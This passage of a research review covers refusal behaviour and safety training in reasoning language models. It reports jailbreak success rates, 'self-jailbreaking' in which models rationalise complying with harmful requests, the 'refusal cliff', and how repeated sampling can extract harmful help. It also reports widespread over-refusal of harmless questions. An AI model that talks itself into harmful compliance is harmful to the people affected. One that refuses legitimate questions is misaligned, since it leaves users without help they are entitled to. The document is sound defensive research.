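Yong and Bach then retrained s1.1-7B from the original chat model, adding 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the 1,000 on science and puzzles. The ASR fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss on the mathematics and science tests. The same recipe cut the ASR of a Llama model from 81.7% to 8.1%. These results are hard to reconcile with a strict trade-off between safety and reasoning, and suggest that much of the safety tax came from teaching the two one after the other, although the retrained model was smaller than the one Huang and colleagues used.

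Retraining was less effective against jailbreaks. On WildJailbreak, a set with thousands of jailbreak tactics, the retrained s1.1-7B still had an ASR of 19.7%, down from 90.7%. The retrained Llama model's was 24.6%, and a version trained on all 1,000 safety examples did only slightly better, at 21.4%. Yong and Bach conclude that safety data needs to include adversarial questions. Their main tests of the retrained model left out harmless questions that look dangerous, so some of the improvement could be over-refusal.

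About 37% of the retrained model's safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking in the chain of thought, where the model made excuses for complying but then refused. The extra training seems to have made the model less compliant in general without much improving its reasoning about harm.

### A penalty on drift

In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (August 2026), Zhu, Zhao and colleagues trained two small Qwen chat models on 10,000 reasoning examples with no harmful content. After training, the 3B model fulfilled 20.3% of 300 harmful prompts, up from 10.0%, and the 7B model fulfilled 25.3%, up from 13.3%.

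They also tested whether a simple classifier could read two things from the models' internal activity. It could still tell harmful from harmless inputs almost perfectly after the training. This is better evidence of recognition than the direct questions that Yong and Bach asked, because the inputs included harmless ones. But a second classifier, which predicted whether the model would refuse, became no better than always guessing the more common outcome. The team calls this a failure of decision, not of perception. The model might also now be making the decision later, during the chain of thought, which they leave for future work. (Related research describes a "refusal cliff" at the end of the chain.)

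Their remedy starts from the original chat model. They fed it 520 harmful prompts, each once with a refusal and once with a compliant reply, and averaged the difference in internal activity to get a "safety direction" for each layer of the network. Reasoning training then minimises:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reasoning}} + \gamma \cdot \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{\ell \in M} d_\ell^2, \qquad d_\ell = (h_\ell^{\text{new}} - h_\ell^{\text{old}}) \cdot S_\ell$$

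The first term is the ordinary training loss. In the second, h is the model's internal activity at layer ℓ, S is the safety direction, and d is how far training has moved the activity along S. M is the set of layers under the penalty, and γ sets the penalty's strength. The second term penalizes any movement along S but leaves training free to change the activity in other directions.

With the penalty, the harmful share returned to 10.0% for the 3B model and fell to 11.3% for the 7B model. The 3B result required penalising fourteen layers, because penalising only seven moved the drift into later ones. Both models ended up 2 to 4 points below their original GPQA scores. The penalty worked partly by making the 7B model write long chains of thought less often, and to that extent it avoided the conflict between reasoning and safety more than it solved it.

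Zhu and colleagues looked for cases where safety fell while reasoning held steady or improved. They found none in a Gemma model, a Ministral model or a 14B Qwen model, or when they trained the 3B model on a different mathematics set. But their definition excludes some failures. The Gemma model did not qualify because its safety results were mixed and it got worse at competition mathematics, but its refusals did not clearly survive either. Ministral is a better counterexample because it did not fulfil more harmful requests, although its reasoning got much worse.

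### Reasoning or missing safety data

Most of the measured damage probably comes from leaving safety examples out of the training data. Earlier work, which both Zhou and colleagues and Yong and Bach cite, found that training on harmless data can weaken refusals in models that don't reason. The early rise in compliance in s1.1-7B fits this explanation, and so does the large effect of adding 50 safety examples. Such a small addition should not have restored refusals so well if reasoning were inherently incompatible with refusing.

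The damage to refusals also varies too much between studies to be a fixed effect of reasoning training. Yong and Bach started from the 7B Qwen2.5 chat model, as did Zhu and colleagues, but one trained version had an ASR of 80.2% and the other 25.3%. The studies used different training data, questions and judging rules, any of which could account for part of the gap.

But some of the harm seems to come from reasoning itself. The experiment with rewritten sentences compared the same model on the same question, so missing safety data can't explain why an excuse and its replacement produced different internal activity. However, Yong and Bach do not report how often the rewritten chains ended in a refusal. They also cite an earlier finding that some reasoning models became substantially safer when forced to skip the chain of thought. This effect is not general either, since switching thinking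 on or off left most outcomes unchanged in the four models that Ri and colleagues tested.

It would help to run a version of the two-copy test for deliberative alignment in which one copy of a chat model learns mathematics from full chains of thought and the other from the answers alone, with no safety data for either. The alternative mathematics dataset that Zhu and colleagues tried comes closest, since its solutions had no marked chain of thought. But that dataset differed in other ways too, and the model's reasoning got worse.

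For companies that do include safety data, the harder problem may be covering the full range of harmful requests. R1 had safety training and was 13 points safer than V3 on the broad policy test, but it was 33 points less safe on misuse of code tools.

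## When a reasoning model decides to refuse

The arguments that reasoning strengthens refusals and that it weakens them both assume that the chain of thought affects whether a model refuses. A third view is that it mostly doesn't. On this view, whether the model will refuse or comply is largely settled by the time it finishes reading the question, and the chain of thought mostly supplies reasons for that outcome. If so, robustness depends on the training that shapes the model's first reaction, and people who read the chain to learn why a model refused may be reading a justification rather than the cause.

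Researchers have tested this by rerunning models from different points in the chain of thought, by looking for signs of a coming refusal in models' internal activity, and by switching thinking off. The third view fits the results fairly well for most questions in the open models they studied. It fits poorly for questions where the model might either refuse or comply, which are the ones that matter most to an attacker.

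### The same question with different chains

If the outcome is fixed before the chain of thought begins, the choice of chain should make no difference. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this with 1,946 questions from five public sets, some plainly harmful and some borderline. Each of four open models wrote five chains per question and five answers per chain, giving up to 25 answers per question. GPT-OSS-20B refused so many of these questions that the team added 500 borderline ones for this comparison. A judge model, which saw the answer but not the chain, scored each answer from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (specific and convincing harmful help).

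The team then compared two standard deviations, which measure how widely the scores spread. One covers all the answers to a question. The other is calculated separately for the answers that follow each chain, then averaged over the chains. Suppose a model writes two chains for a question, and it always refuses after the first and always gives full harmful help after the second. The standard deviation over all the answers would be large, but the average within chains would be zero.

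| Answers | Scores | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| After chain 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| After chain 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| All ten together | five 0s and five 1s | 0.5 |

Here the chain accounts for all of the variation. If each chain had led to an even mix of refusals and help, the spread within chains would also have been about 0.5, and the choice of chain would have explained none of the variation.

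In all four models, the answers varied less once the chain was fixed.

| Model | Average score | Spread over all answers | Spread within a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Some of this fall is probably an artefact, because standard deviations tend to be smaller in small samples. If a model gave harmful help on a question one time in twenty, regardless of what its chain contained, the standard deviation would average about 0.18 over 25 answers but only 0.09 over five. If it did so half the time, the average would fall only from 0.49 to 0.43. The averages for the two distilled models are therefore weaker evidence than they look.

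The artefact can't explain the 93% fall in GPT-OSS-20B's spread or the results on some individual questions. On one question about identity theft, the distilled Llama model's five chains led to average scores of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, and answers following the same chain always agreed, so the chain clearly matters on such questions.

The table also shows that most questions are not like this, at least for GPT-OSS-20B. Its spread over all answers was only 0.045, so it nearly always treated a given question the same way. The outcome may have been fixed in advance, but Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that a model could also reach the same decision every time by thinking.

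### Where the outcome settles

To find where in the chain the outcome settles, the team cut chains off after each sentence and had the model finish from there ten times. If the ten completions were split between refusal and help, the outcome was still open at that point. They tested two models on 32 questions each, choosing only questions where different chains led to very different outcomes but answers from the same chain agreed.

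In the distilled Llama model, the outcome usually settled early, often after the first sentence, while in GPT-OSS-20B it settled gradually over the chain of thought.

The team then gave the distilled Llama model various opening sentences and sampled 15 completions from each. On the identity theft question, five openings with very similar meanings produced average scores from 0.00 to 0.98. The same openings had broadly similar effects on the distilled Qwen model, with scores from 0.13 to 1.00. Both models were trained on R1's outputs, so they may have learned the same associations between certain openings and refusal, though the researchers did not test R1 itself.

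This fragility is worrying because a user who asks the same question several times, without a jailbreak, may eventually get a chain of thought whose opening leads the model to help.

Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may be the cause, because a small model that imitates a large one's chains could learn what deliberation looks like without learning to use it. GPT-OSS-20B, by contrast, was trained with deliberative alignment. The explanation is plausible, but the two models also differ in size, and the team picked the 32 questions separately for each. The printed examples for the distilled model include identity theft and a fake news story meant to cause panic. Those for GPT-OSS-20B include a question about which phrases might unintentionally trigger thoughts of self-harm and a request for a post arguing against surrogacy. Almost any model might take longer to decide whether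 to refuse the second kind, so the difference between the models may come partly from the questions.

The team also found that interfering with internal activity linked to refusal made all four models more compliant. This worked less reliably than in chat models and somewhat reduced the models' general ability.

### Predicting the outcome before thinking starts

Ri and colleagues make the main case for the third view. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning, using 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them jailbreak attempts, and 6,750 harmless ones that models tend to refuse. For each response, they recorded the model's internal state at the first token of the chain of thought, then trained a probe, a simple classifier, on these states to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal.

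The probes achieved an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) between 0.84 and 0.95 on prompts they had not been trained on. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen response that ended in refusal than to a randomly chosen one that ended in compliance, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. For yes-or-no predictions, the probes' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on refusals and on compliant answers) was between 76% and 88%.

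The first word of the chain barely helped with the same prediction, so the probe was using more than the text. Yang and colleagues similarly report that DeepSeek's distilled models nearly always open with a word like "Okay", even when they go on to refuse. Ri and colleagues also trained probes at 20 points along the prompt. The signal was weak for most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end, just before the model started to write.

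These results show that whether a model will refuse is predictable, but not that the model has already decided. The probe may detect how alarming a question is, and the model may still need its chain of thought to get from that to a refusal. The probe also got 12% to 24% of predictions wrong on the balanced measure, and these errors may well include the questions on which thinking matters most.

Early predictability is also not necessarily a flaw. Ri and colleagues note that some prompts are so clear that a model can get them right without deliberating. They cite similar work on reasoning, where probes could often predict the final answer from the first few tokens on easy problems but did much worse on hard ones. If most of the test prompts are easy to classify, a probe should do well even on a model that deliberates properly about the rest.

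### What the rest of the chain adds

To test what the chain contributes, the team sampled eight chains for each prompt and cut each one off at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. From each cut, they sampled eight final answers and measured how much those answers disagreed:

$$V = 4q(1-q)$$

Here q is the share of answers that are refusals. If half are refusals, q = 0.5 and V = 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, the highest possible value. If 95% are refusals, V = 4 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.19, and if all the answers agree, V = 0.

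The average was below 0.2 in every model after the first 20% of the chain, and it fell further after that. Ri and colleagues conclude that the later part of the chain mostly completes what the early part has begun. An average of 0.19 could mean that every chain is about 95% settled by then, or that 81% of chains are completely settled and the other 19% are still equally likely to end either way. In the second case, the outcomes of those 19% would depend heavily on the rest of the chain.

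The baseline is also generous. The team compares its results with 0.875, the average disagreement that coin tosses would produce with eight answers per cut. But Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the harmful prompts and refused only 6.0% of the harmless ones. A model that ignored its chain and refused at random at those two rates would average about 0.29, and a result below 0.2 is not very far from that. GPT-OSS-20B refuses much more often, and the same calculation gives about 0.78, so its low disagreement is much better evidence that the early part of its chain matters.

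The formula compares answers from the same point in the chain, so it can't show whether a model would answer differently after thinking for longer. In a separate test, more thinking made most of the models more likely to comply and GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse, just as switching thinking on had done. Forcing the models to think past their normal stopping point made little further difference.

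Some chains of thought look like real deliberation, in which the model leans towards helping, then shifts towards refusing. To test whether such shifts affect the answer, Ri and colleagues sampled four chains for each of 500 prompts and had three other language models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, compliance or neither. Between 15% and 34% of chains contained at least one change of stance. For each change, the team sampled 100 answers from just before it and 100 from just after.

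In 71% to 92% of cases, the change of stance made no statistically significant difference to how often the model refused. Ri and colleagues call these changes "performative". About three quarters of all changes came when at least 95% of the answers already had the same outcome. The test would have missed some small effects, since a rise in refusals from 50% to 60% would not normally be significant with samples of this size. But most of the apparent changes of stance do seem to have had little influence on whether the model refused.

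The rest had an effect, and 87% to 98% of them moved the answer in the direction the text suggested. So these models rarely change their answers while thinking, although they can.

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a similar pattern. Most reasoning chains stayed safe throughout, like a "rubber-stamp", and those that turned to harmful ideas tended not to return to safe ones. The paper treats this as a missed opportunity, because a model might need to consider the harmful reading of an ambiguous prompt before ruling it out.

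### Switching thinking off

A simpler test is to compare a model's answers with and without a chain of thought. Ri and colleagues compared 32 answers per prompt in each mode, and the majority outcome was the same for most prompts.

Checking only whether most responses to a prompt are refusals can hide real changes. A prompt whose refusal rate falls from 90% to 55% counts as unchanged, although the drop would matter to an attacker. The team therefore also tried measures that count any change in the refusal rate. These mostly supported the same conclusion, although Phi-4-Reasoning was a mild exception.

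Averages can also hide changes within individual subjects. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, reasoning barely changed the overall non-compliance rate of any of the four models. But with reasoning on, Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 70% to 38% on questions about indiscriminate weapons and rose from 80% to 100% on privacy questions, while Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 90% to 70% on election questions. These categories have only about ten questions each, and each model answered each question once with reasoning and once without, so the changes reflect only a few answers and may be noise.

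Reasoning had a larger effect on how often Qwen3-32B explained its refusals. The model gave no reason in 18.3% of its refusals with reasoning off and in 8.9% with it on. We would expect this under the third view if the reasoning chain supplies justifications for a decision the model has already made. But for GPT-5.3, the share of refusals without a reason rose from 9.1% to 14.7% when reasoning was on.

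The best evidence against the third view comes from larger, closed models. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 compares four of the company's models with extended thinking on and off. One test used 70,000 harmful prompts, rewritten in various ways to make the bad intent less obvious. Another used 70,000 harmless prompts given academic framing and elaborate justifications.

| Model | Harmful prompts answered harmfully, thinking off | Same, thinking on | Harmless prompts refused, thinking off | Same, thinking on |
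|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.89% | 0.75% | 0.06% | 0.02% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.87% | 0.58% | 0.95% | 0.71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.56% | 1.65% | 11.69% | 5.32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.95% | 1.81% | 7.15% | 4.87% |

Thinking reduced both harmful answers and needless refusals in the two Opus models. It cut Sonnet 4.5's needless refusals by more than half with almost no change in harmful answers. Only Haiku 4.5 showed the kind of trade-off Ri and colleagues found, with fewer needless refusals but nearly twice as many harmful answers.

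According to Anthropic, Sonnet 4.5 tended to treat a long, detailed justification as a possible attempt to fake legitimacy. In one such prompt, a user claiming to be a medical student asked about the common symptoms of chemical exposure. Extended thinking may have helped the model correct this initial judgment and identify the question itself as harmless, but Anthropic does not explain why thinking had an effect.

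Most changes in the table are small in absolute terms because all four models handled the great majority of prompts correctly in both modes. The third view holds to that extent. But Sonnet 4.5's results show that thinking can correct a poor first reaction without simply making the model more compliant.

The difference from the open models could be due to training, size or the prompts. Most of Ri and colleagues' harmful prompts were adversarial jailbreaks, while Anthropic's were ordinary requests with the intent toned down.

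### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, argue that in some models the decisive moment comes at the very end of the chain. They trained a probe on 256 examples, a mix of refusals of harmful prompts and normal answers to ordinary ones. They then used it to give every token, from the start of the prompt to the end of the chain, a "refusal score" between 0 and 1.

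In models that did badly on safety tests, including DeepSeek's distilled ones, the score rose gradually and levelled off about as high as in safer models of the same family. It then dropped abruptly over the last few tokens, the fixed markers that close the chain of thought. The team calls this drop the refusal cliff. Safer models such as Phi-4 and Qwen3's thinking version showed little or no cliff, and in some cases their scores rose at the end.

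Yin and colleagues interpret this to mean that the weaker models detect the harm and are set to refuse until something suppresses the refusal. They traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Switching off 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate in poorly protected models below 10%. This is better evidence of a cause than a probe alone can give, because changing the model changed its answers.

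They also used the cliff to choose training data. From a set of about 40,000 safety examples, they picked the 700 on which the refusal score fell furthest. Training on these 700 lowered the distilled Llama model's ASR on one set of harmful questions from 32.0% to 5.0%, while training on the full set lowered it to 2.5%. Their main results do not include harmless questions that look dangerous, so some of the gain may come from over-refusal.

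If this interpretation is right, the third view is wrong about these models, because the outcome changes long after the first token. But the probe's training refusals all came from harmful prompts, and its normal answers all came from ordinary ones, so a probe that detected only whether the topic was harmful would have done just as well in training. The long plateau may therefore reflect detection of a harmful topic rather than an intention to refuse.

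Other work suggests that a model can recognize harm without deciding to refuse. Zhu and colleagues found that reasoning training left recognition of harm almost intact while their refusal classifier stopped working. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) describes a small test on medical requests. Signs of a safety concern appeared while the model was still reading for 11 of the 14 harmful requests that it refused, and for none of 20 harmless ones. But they also appeared for six harmful requests that the model went on to fulfil. Signs of an explicit refusal were largely absent until the model began to answer. The test included only 20 harmful requests, so it is limited evidence, but it gives a reason not to treat recognizing harm as a decision to refuse.

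Yang and colleagues found a sharp drop in refusal-related activity at the opposite end of the chain in the same distilled Llama and Qwen models. They took directions in internal activity that are linked to refusal in the matching chat models, then measured how strongly the distilled models' activity pointed the same way. The distilled models partly tracked the chat models while reading a harmful prompt, but this match weakened at the first token of the chain.

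To test whether the opening of the chain affects refusal, the team made the models begin with a single safety-related word. This cut the distilled Llama model's ASR from 37.4% to 4.5% and the distilled Qwen model's from 49.2% to 20.1%, so the opening can cause a refusal as well as predict one. But a longer opening of the same kind also raised the Llama model's over-refusal rate from 5.2% to 22.4%. Ri and colleagues saw the same side effect with many of the defences they compared.

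The two drops may be different events, because the two papers measured them differently. Yang and colleagues measured how closely a distilled model resembles a chat model that is about to refuse. A model that is about to think is not yet about to produce an apology, so some drop at the first token would be expected even if it refused later. Yin and colleagues may have been measuring recognition of harm, which could easily last through the whole chain and fade as the model starts its answer.

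### How the findings fit together

Another measurement by Ri and colleagues may connect the start and end of the chain. At each point, they compared the internal states of chains that ended in refusal with those of chains that ended in compliance. In nine models, the difference was large at the first token, small through the middle and large again at the end. A refusal cliff would help produce the second half of this pattern. If chains that lead to harmful answers still look like refusals in the middle, the two groups will be hard to tell apart until the harmful chains stop looking like refusals. This explanation is only partial, because the pattern also appeared in models of the kind that showed no cliff.

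The apparent conflict over whether chains matter comes mainly from the choice of questions. For their sentence-by-sentence experiment, Yamaguchi and colleagues chose questions on which different chains led to different outcomes, whereas Ri and colleagues pooled all their prompts. Suppose that on 80 out of 100 questions a model makes the same decision whatever the chain, and that the chain decides the other 20. A probe that got the 80 right and guessed on the rest would be correct 90% of the time, while someone who studied only the 20 would find that the chain decided every outcome.

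GPT-OSS-20B, which appears in both studies, may be a real example. Its decisions took shape gradually on the 32 selected questions, but it responded to most questions so consistently that such cases would hardly affect a pooled average. The two studies conflict even less on the distilled Llama model. If the first sentence of the chain often settles the outcome, cutting the chain at 20% would usually leave that sentence in place. Ri and colleagues would count that as an early decision, while Yamaguchi and colleagues would count it as one made during the chain.

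The evidence that reasoning models decide whether to refuse early in their thinking is much better than the evidence that they decide before thinking. The probe supports a decision before thinking, but only by prediction. Experiments that changed the opening of the chain of thought and kept the question the same found large effects, at least in the distilled models. These models often haven't decided whether to refuse when they finish reading the question, but they decide soon afterwards.

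Undecided questions matter far more for robustness than one would expect from their number, because repeated attempts can succeed on them but not on questions where every chain leads to refusal. If one chain in ten leads to harmful help on some question, the model will refuse 90% of the time and look fairly safe in a test with one attempt. But an attacker who asks ten times, with a fresh chain each time, has a 65% chance of getting help at least once.

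It is unclear how far these findings apply to the leading models of late 2026. The experiments on what happens inside the chain all used open models of moderate size, and the main models in both Yamaguchi's and Ri's studies had no more than about 20 billion parameters. Ri and colleagues did find the same pattern of internal differences in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, so it persists with a modest increase in scale. But outside researchers can't read the internal states of closed models or restart their chains at will. The Claude results also suggest that at least some closed models make better use of their thinking.

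## Whether safety training carries over to unfamiliar questions

Developers can train a model on only a small fraction of the harmful questions people might ask. How it responds to the rest depends on what it learned from those examples. If it learned to recognise harm, it should refuse unfamiliar harmful questions and still answer harmless ones. If it only learned to refuse more often, its ASR on unfamiliar questions will also be lower, but its over-refusal rate will rise.

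In an extreme example from *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, with no other kind of harmful question and no harmless ones in the training data. Unsafe answers on three general sets of harmful questions fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, but the model also refused 74% of the harmless questions in XSTest, up from 2%. Those questions contain alarming words or touch on sensitive topics, so a model that relies on such cues will refuse them.

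### Separating recognition from caution

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates the two effects. Suppose that every question looks dangerous to the model to some degree, and that the model refuses when the degree passes a threshold. If the degrees follow one normal curve for harmful questions and another of equal width for harmless ones, the distance between the curves is:

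$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

H is the share of harmful questions that the model refuses, and F is the share of harmless questions that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. d′ rises when the model gets better at recognizing harmful questions. Lowering the threshold for refusal raises both H and F but leaves d′ the same.

In another experiment, López-Ávila and colleagues trained a model to better distinguish harmful questions from harmless ones. They wrote pairs of political questions on the same topic, one asking for manipulation and the other harmless. A model trained without the harmless questions refused 91.9% of the harmful questions in a held-out set of pairs, but also 32.9% of the harmless ones. After the team added about 5,000 harmless questions from the pairs to the training data, those figures were 87.7% and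 4.2%. If only the model's threshold for refusing had changed, reducing over-refusal to 4.2% would have cut refusals of the harmful questions to about 54%.

So training can teach a model to recognise harm, at least in questions similar to its training examples. The held-out pairs were also about politics and came from an earlier version of the same pipeline. The team has not fully checked them for near-duplicates of the training questions.

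### Training on examples of safety reasoning

Supervised methods give the model responses to imitate. They differ mainly in who writes the responses and how much of each one the model has to copy.

To build *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) relied on variety and strict selection. They collected about 530,000 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left about 41,000 in eight categories. DeepSeek-R1, prompted with a safety policy for the relevant category, wrote a chain of thought and an answer for each instruction. GPT-4o then graded the responses from 0 to 10 on safety, use of the relevant rules and soundness of reasoning. Only 2,368 scored 10 on all three, and the team cut these to 1,000, balanced across categories and sources.

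Training DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B model on the 1,000 examples raised its average rate of safe responses on four test sets from 45.4% to 93.3%. On WildJailbreak, the rate rose from 50.0% to 87.6%.

The team also ran a test close to the two-copy test that would separate the effect of reasoning from that of safety training. They trained a second copy of the model on the same questions and answers with the chains of thought removed. It gave safe responses 79.2% of the time on average and 66.4% on WildJailbreak, so the reasoning seems to have helped. The result was reversed in ordinary chat models. A Llama 8B chat model gave safe responses on WildJailbreak 99.6% of the time after training on answers alone, but 87.2% when the chains were included. The benefit may therefore come from training on examples that match how a model already responds, rather than from reasoning itself. The comparison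 also doesn't measure over-refusal, so some of the copies that seem safer may just be more cautious.

STAR-1 contains only harmful questions, so it doesn't show a model when to answer. Wang and colleagues found that their trained models refused about 31% of harmless XSTest questions, averaged over two models. Adding 915 harmless questions that resembled the harmful ones cut the refusal rate to about 22%, but also lowered the share of safe responses from 94.0% to 90.3%.

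SafePath supervises only the short safety reminder that opens the chain of thought, and leaves the rest to the model. This can work only if the model can already continue sensibly from the reminder.

In *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), the model writes its own training examples. Lee and colleagues put an instruction before each harmful question, telling the model that the question is harmful and that it should refuse. The model writes a chain of thought and a refusal, and a separate safety classifier filters out unsafe responses. Lee and colleagues then remove the instruction and train the model to give the same response to the question alone. For harmless questions, the model answers without an instruction, and the answers that pass the classifier also become training data.

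The argument for self-written examples uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure that Kini and colleagues used for drift. If r is the distribution of safe training responses to a question and p is the original model, then:

$$D(r \parallel p) = -\log \alpha + D(r \parallel p^{+})$$

Here α is the share of the model's own responses that the classifier accepts, and p⁺ is the distribution of those accepted responses. The first term is the same for any set of safe examples. The second term is zero only if the examples follow p⁺, so examples from another model usually increase it. The refusal instruction also increases it by changing which refusals the model writes.

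That instruction is essential. Lee and colleagues average three harmful-answer rates and the over-refusal rate on XSTest into a combined error rate. For Qwen3-8B, this rate was 19.6% before training and 4.5% after ThinkSafe. When they left out the instruction and kept only questions for which all five sampled responses were safe, the error rate was 21.3%. That filter mostly selects questions the model already handles well, so the model had little to learn from them.

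### Training with rewards

In reinforcement learning for mathematics, a program can check the final answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, treat refusal in much the same way. Each training question has a label, harmful or harmless, and a program searches the answer for stock refusal phrases. Leaving out the weights, the reward is:

$$R = \begin{cases} f + v & \text{for a harmful question} \\ f - v + h & \text{for a harmless question} \end{cases}$$

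The term v is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it doesn't, f rewards the required format, and h is a bonus for answers that are more helpful than average. No reward depends on any discussion of safety in the chain of thought.

In a Qwen chat model with 3 billion parameters, the method cut the success rate of an automated jailbreak attack from 67.7% to 4.6%. The model also handled more harmless lookalike questions correctly, 91.3% compared with 88.9% before. In the 7-billion-parameter version, that share fell from 96.3% to 93.1%, so the method did not always avoid the trade-off between safety and handling harmless questions correctly. None of these were reasoning models.

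Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, score the reasoning as well. GPT-4o gives each response to a harmful question four scores:

- whether the chain of thought assesses the question's safety
- whether the chain and the answer are free of harmful content
- whether the answer agrees with the chain
- whether the answer offers something useful, such as a safe alternative

The team calls these rewards verifiable, but they depend on a language model's judgement, guided by notes that another model wrote for each question. Harmless questions have separate rewards, which the model being trained earns by concluding that the question is fine and then answering it.

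To protect reasoning ability (the loss that Huang and colleagues call the safety tax), Sun and colleagues compare two directions at each training step. One is the change in the model's parameters that would improve safety, g_s, and the other is the change that would improve reasoning, g_r. If they conflict, the safety change loses the part that points against reasoning:

$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\; g_s \cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

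### When every attempt is unsafe

SAVeR² uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the form of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. GRPO has no fixed standard for a good response, and scores each one relative to a group of responses to the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here r_i is the reward for response i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose two of eight responses are safe and get a reward of 1, while the other six get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each safe response scores about +1.7 and each unsafe one about −0.6. Training makes the safe ones more likely. If all eight are unsafe, or all eight are safe, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

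Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, identify this problem. If the model responds safely to a question with probability p, a group of G responses contains both kinds with probability:

$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

If a model answers a question safely with probability p, the chance that a group of eight responses includes both safe and unsafe ones is 99% when p is 50%, 34% when p is 5%, and 8% when p is 1%. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group, so it gives the least guidance on the questions where a model is most reliably unsafe. Those may well include kinds of harm that its earlier training missed, where transfer matters most. In the team's trial, half of the groups were entirely unsafe.

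GRPO training often includes a bonus for varied output, which makes this problem worse. The bonus is meant to stop the model from settling on one response too early, but it still applies when the safety scores are all zero, so the model produces a wider range of unsafe responses. Chen and colleagues observed this on difficult questions, where the rate of unsafe responses stayed high while their meanings became more diverse.

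The proposed remedy, Beacon, also trains the model on a safe reference response to each harmful question, so it can learn even when all its attempts fail. The references come from ThinkSafe's data. For harmless questions, the reward reflects usefulness and honesty as well as safety, and a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

On Qwen3-8B, adding the reference responses raised the share of safe attempts on harmful questions from 24% to 50%, but it also raised over-refusal from 10.2% to 14.4%. Adding the two measures for harmless questions then reduced over-refusal to 1.2%.

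### Nine defences on difficult questions

Ri and colleagues tested nine defences on their 2,500 harmful questions and on 2,885 harmless ones. They left out the easier standard sets of harmful questions because the models already did too well on them for a defence to show much improvement. Six of the defences involve training, and the other three insert safety reminders into the chain of thought as the model writes it. Four classifiers judged whether each response was a refusal. The table gives ASR first and over-refusal second.

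| Defence | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% / 6.0% | 47.3% / 38.5% | 26.5% / 44.9% |
| SafePath's opening, inserted without training | 68.2% / 13.5% | 31.9% / 71.9% | 22.5% / 48.8% |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% / 45.5% | 35.8% / 45.3% | 71.7% / 14.8% |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% / 44.6% | 40.8% / 40.8% | 18.8% / 52.3% |

Ri and colleagues conclude that the defences mostly trade one kind of error for the other. The signal detection formula largely supports this. If STAR-1 had only lowered Qwen3-8B's threshold, over-refusal would have risen to about 42%, close to the 45.5% observed. ThinkSafe did slightly better than a change of threshold. With that change alone, over-refusal on Qwen3-8B would have been about 53%, but it was 44.6%, and on the other two models it was 3 to 4 points lower than expected. This suggests that ThinkSafe improved recognition, though only a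 little compared with how much it increased caution.

Some defences left models almost unable to distinguish harmful questions from harmless ones. After training with STAIR, another of the nine, Qwen3-8B refused 46.2% of the harmful questions and 45.3% of the harmless ones. With SafePath's opening inserted, Phi-4-Reasoning refused more of the harmless questions (71.9%) than of the harmful ones (68.1%).

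Training GPT-OSS-20B on STAR-1 made it comply with far more harmful requests, even though every example in STAR-1 is a safe response to a harmful question. This may be because GPT-OSS-20B had already learned its own way of reasoning about safety through deliberative alignment, and imitating DeepSeek-R1's reasoning disrupted it. SafeKey, which uses the same examples, had nearly the same effect, but ThinkSafe, which uses examples the model wrote itself, did not. These results fit Lee and colleagues' argument that examples from another model move a model further from its own behaviour.

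With the reminders, models changed stance in their chain of thought less often in 22 of 24 comparisons, although the reminders were meant to make them deliberate more. The comparisons covered both all changes and only those that affected the answer. The trained models that Ri and colleagues examined also did not consistently show more changes that affected the answer.

### Why other papers report almost no cost

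Lee and colleagues report a very different result for ThinkSafe. On Qwen3-8B, over-refusal rose only from 0.4% to 1.2%, while harmful answers on HarmBench, a common set of harmful questions, fell from 35.1% to 9.1%. Chen and colleagues report 4.0% harmful answers on HarmBench for Beacon, also with 1.2% over-refusal.

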